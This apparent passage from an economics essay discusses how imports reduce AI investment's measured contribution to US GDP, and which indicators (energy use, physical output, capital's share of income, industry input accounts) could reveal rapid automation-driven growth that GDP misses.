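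Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and imports don't add to US GDP. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate how much AI investment adds to growth after subtracting imported computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026), also citing Soto and colleagues, gives 0.63 points for the same quarter. Both figures are smaller than BEA's 0.9-point revision to its first estimate of third-quarter growth.

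Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP would be about 0.3% lower without the data center boom, or 0.6% lower without both the boom and the rise in stock prices that came with it. The simulation accounts for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing, but leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues find that those gains appear small so far.

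A country's measured growth would also depend on whether it built or imported its robots. A country that imported them might record little growth while the country that built them recorded explosive growth. World GDP would include the new robots wherever they were built.

US and British statisticians are working on accounts that measure AI separately. BEA's director promised experimental estimates of the size of the American AI economy by the end of 2026 (Arora 2026). *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a similar project at Britain's Office for National Statistics. These accounts should make AI production much easier to find, but turning spending into real output will still require a price index.

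### Signs of an expansion that GDP missed

If robots multiplied while GDP barely grew, energy use would probably be the clearest sign. Suppose the number of robots doubled every year for ten years, and each new robot used 90% less energy than today's. That efficiency gain would offset only the first few doublings, and the robots would still use about 100 times as much energy as at the start.

Energy is a poor measure of how much AI accomplishes. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI data centers' spending on power doubled in 2025, while computing tripled and quality-adjusted output rose 24-fold. Explosive growth in software alone could therefore have little effect on energy statistics. Explosive industrial growth would show up in them, because mining, melting and moving materials takes energy.

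The link between energy and GDP can also mislead. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.41 between Irish data centers' electricity use and Ireland's GDP over 16 recent quarters. The correlation vanished when the researchers replaced GDP with gross national product, which leaves out profits belonging to foreign owners. Multinational companies' tax arrangements had probably produced most of the correlation. With so few quarters, either result could be partly chance, but the difference between them is a good reason to compare energy use with factory output as well as with GDP.

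Statisticians could also count physical output, such as tons of steel and cement, numbers of robots or total computing power. Machinery and construction would be useful to watch because, in Binder's calculations, they make up a much larger share of a self-reproducing economy than of today's. These counts do not depend on prices, so a robot would count the same however cheap robots became. But because they leave out prices, they also cannot show whether anyone benefits. A count of robots would treat useless ones the same as useful ones, and better ones the same as worse ones.

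Capital's share of income would be a good sign of automation in some economies but not others. If machines replaced workers throughout production, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners. But if people spent most of their money on one another's services, most income would still go to workers, however many robots there were. GDP would be most likely to miss the expansion in this second kind of economy, where capital's share would also be least useful.

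If land were the bottleneck, income from property could rise without robots earning much of it, so statisticians would need to separate rent on land from the return on machines. Industry data would also help. BEA (2026) describes an account, which it produces with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that divides each industry's inputs into capital, labor, energy, materials and services. If robot factories kept doubling their output while using more machines and energy but no more labor, this account could show it even while GDP growth stayed at 2%. The network-adjusted capital share could show whether their suppliers had also stopped needing workers.
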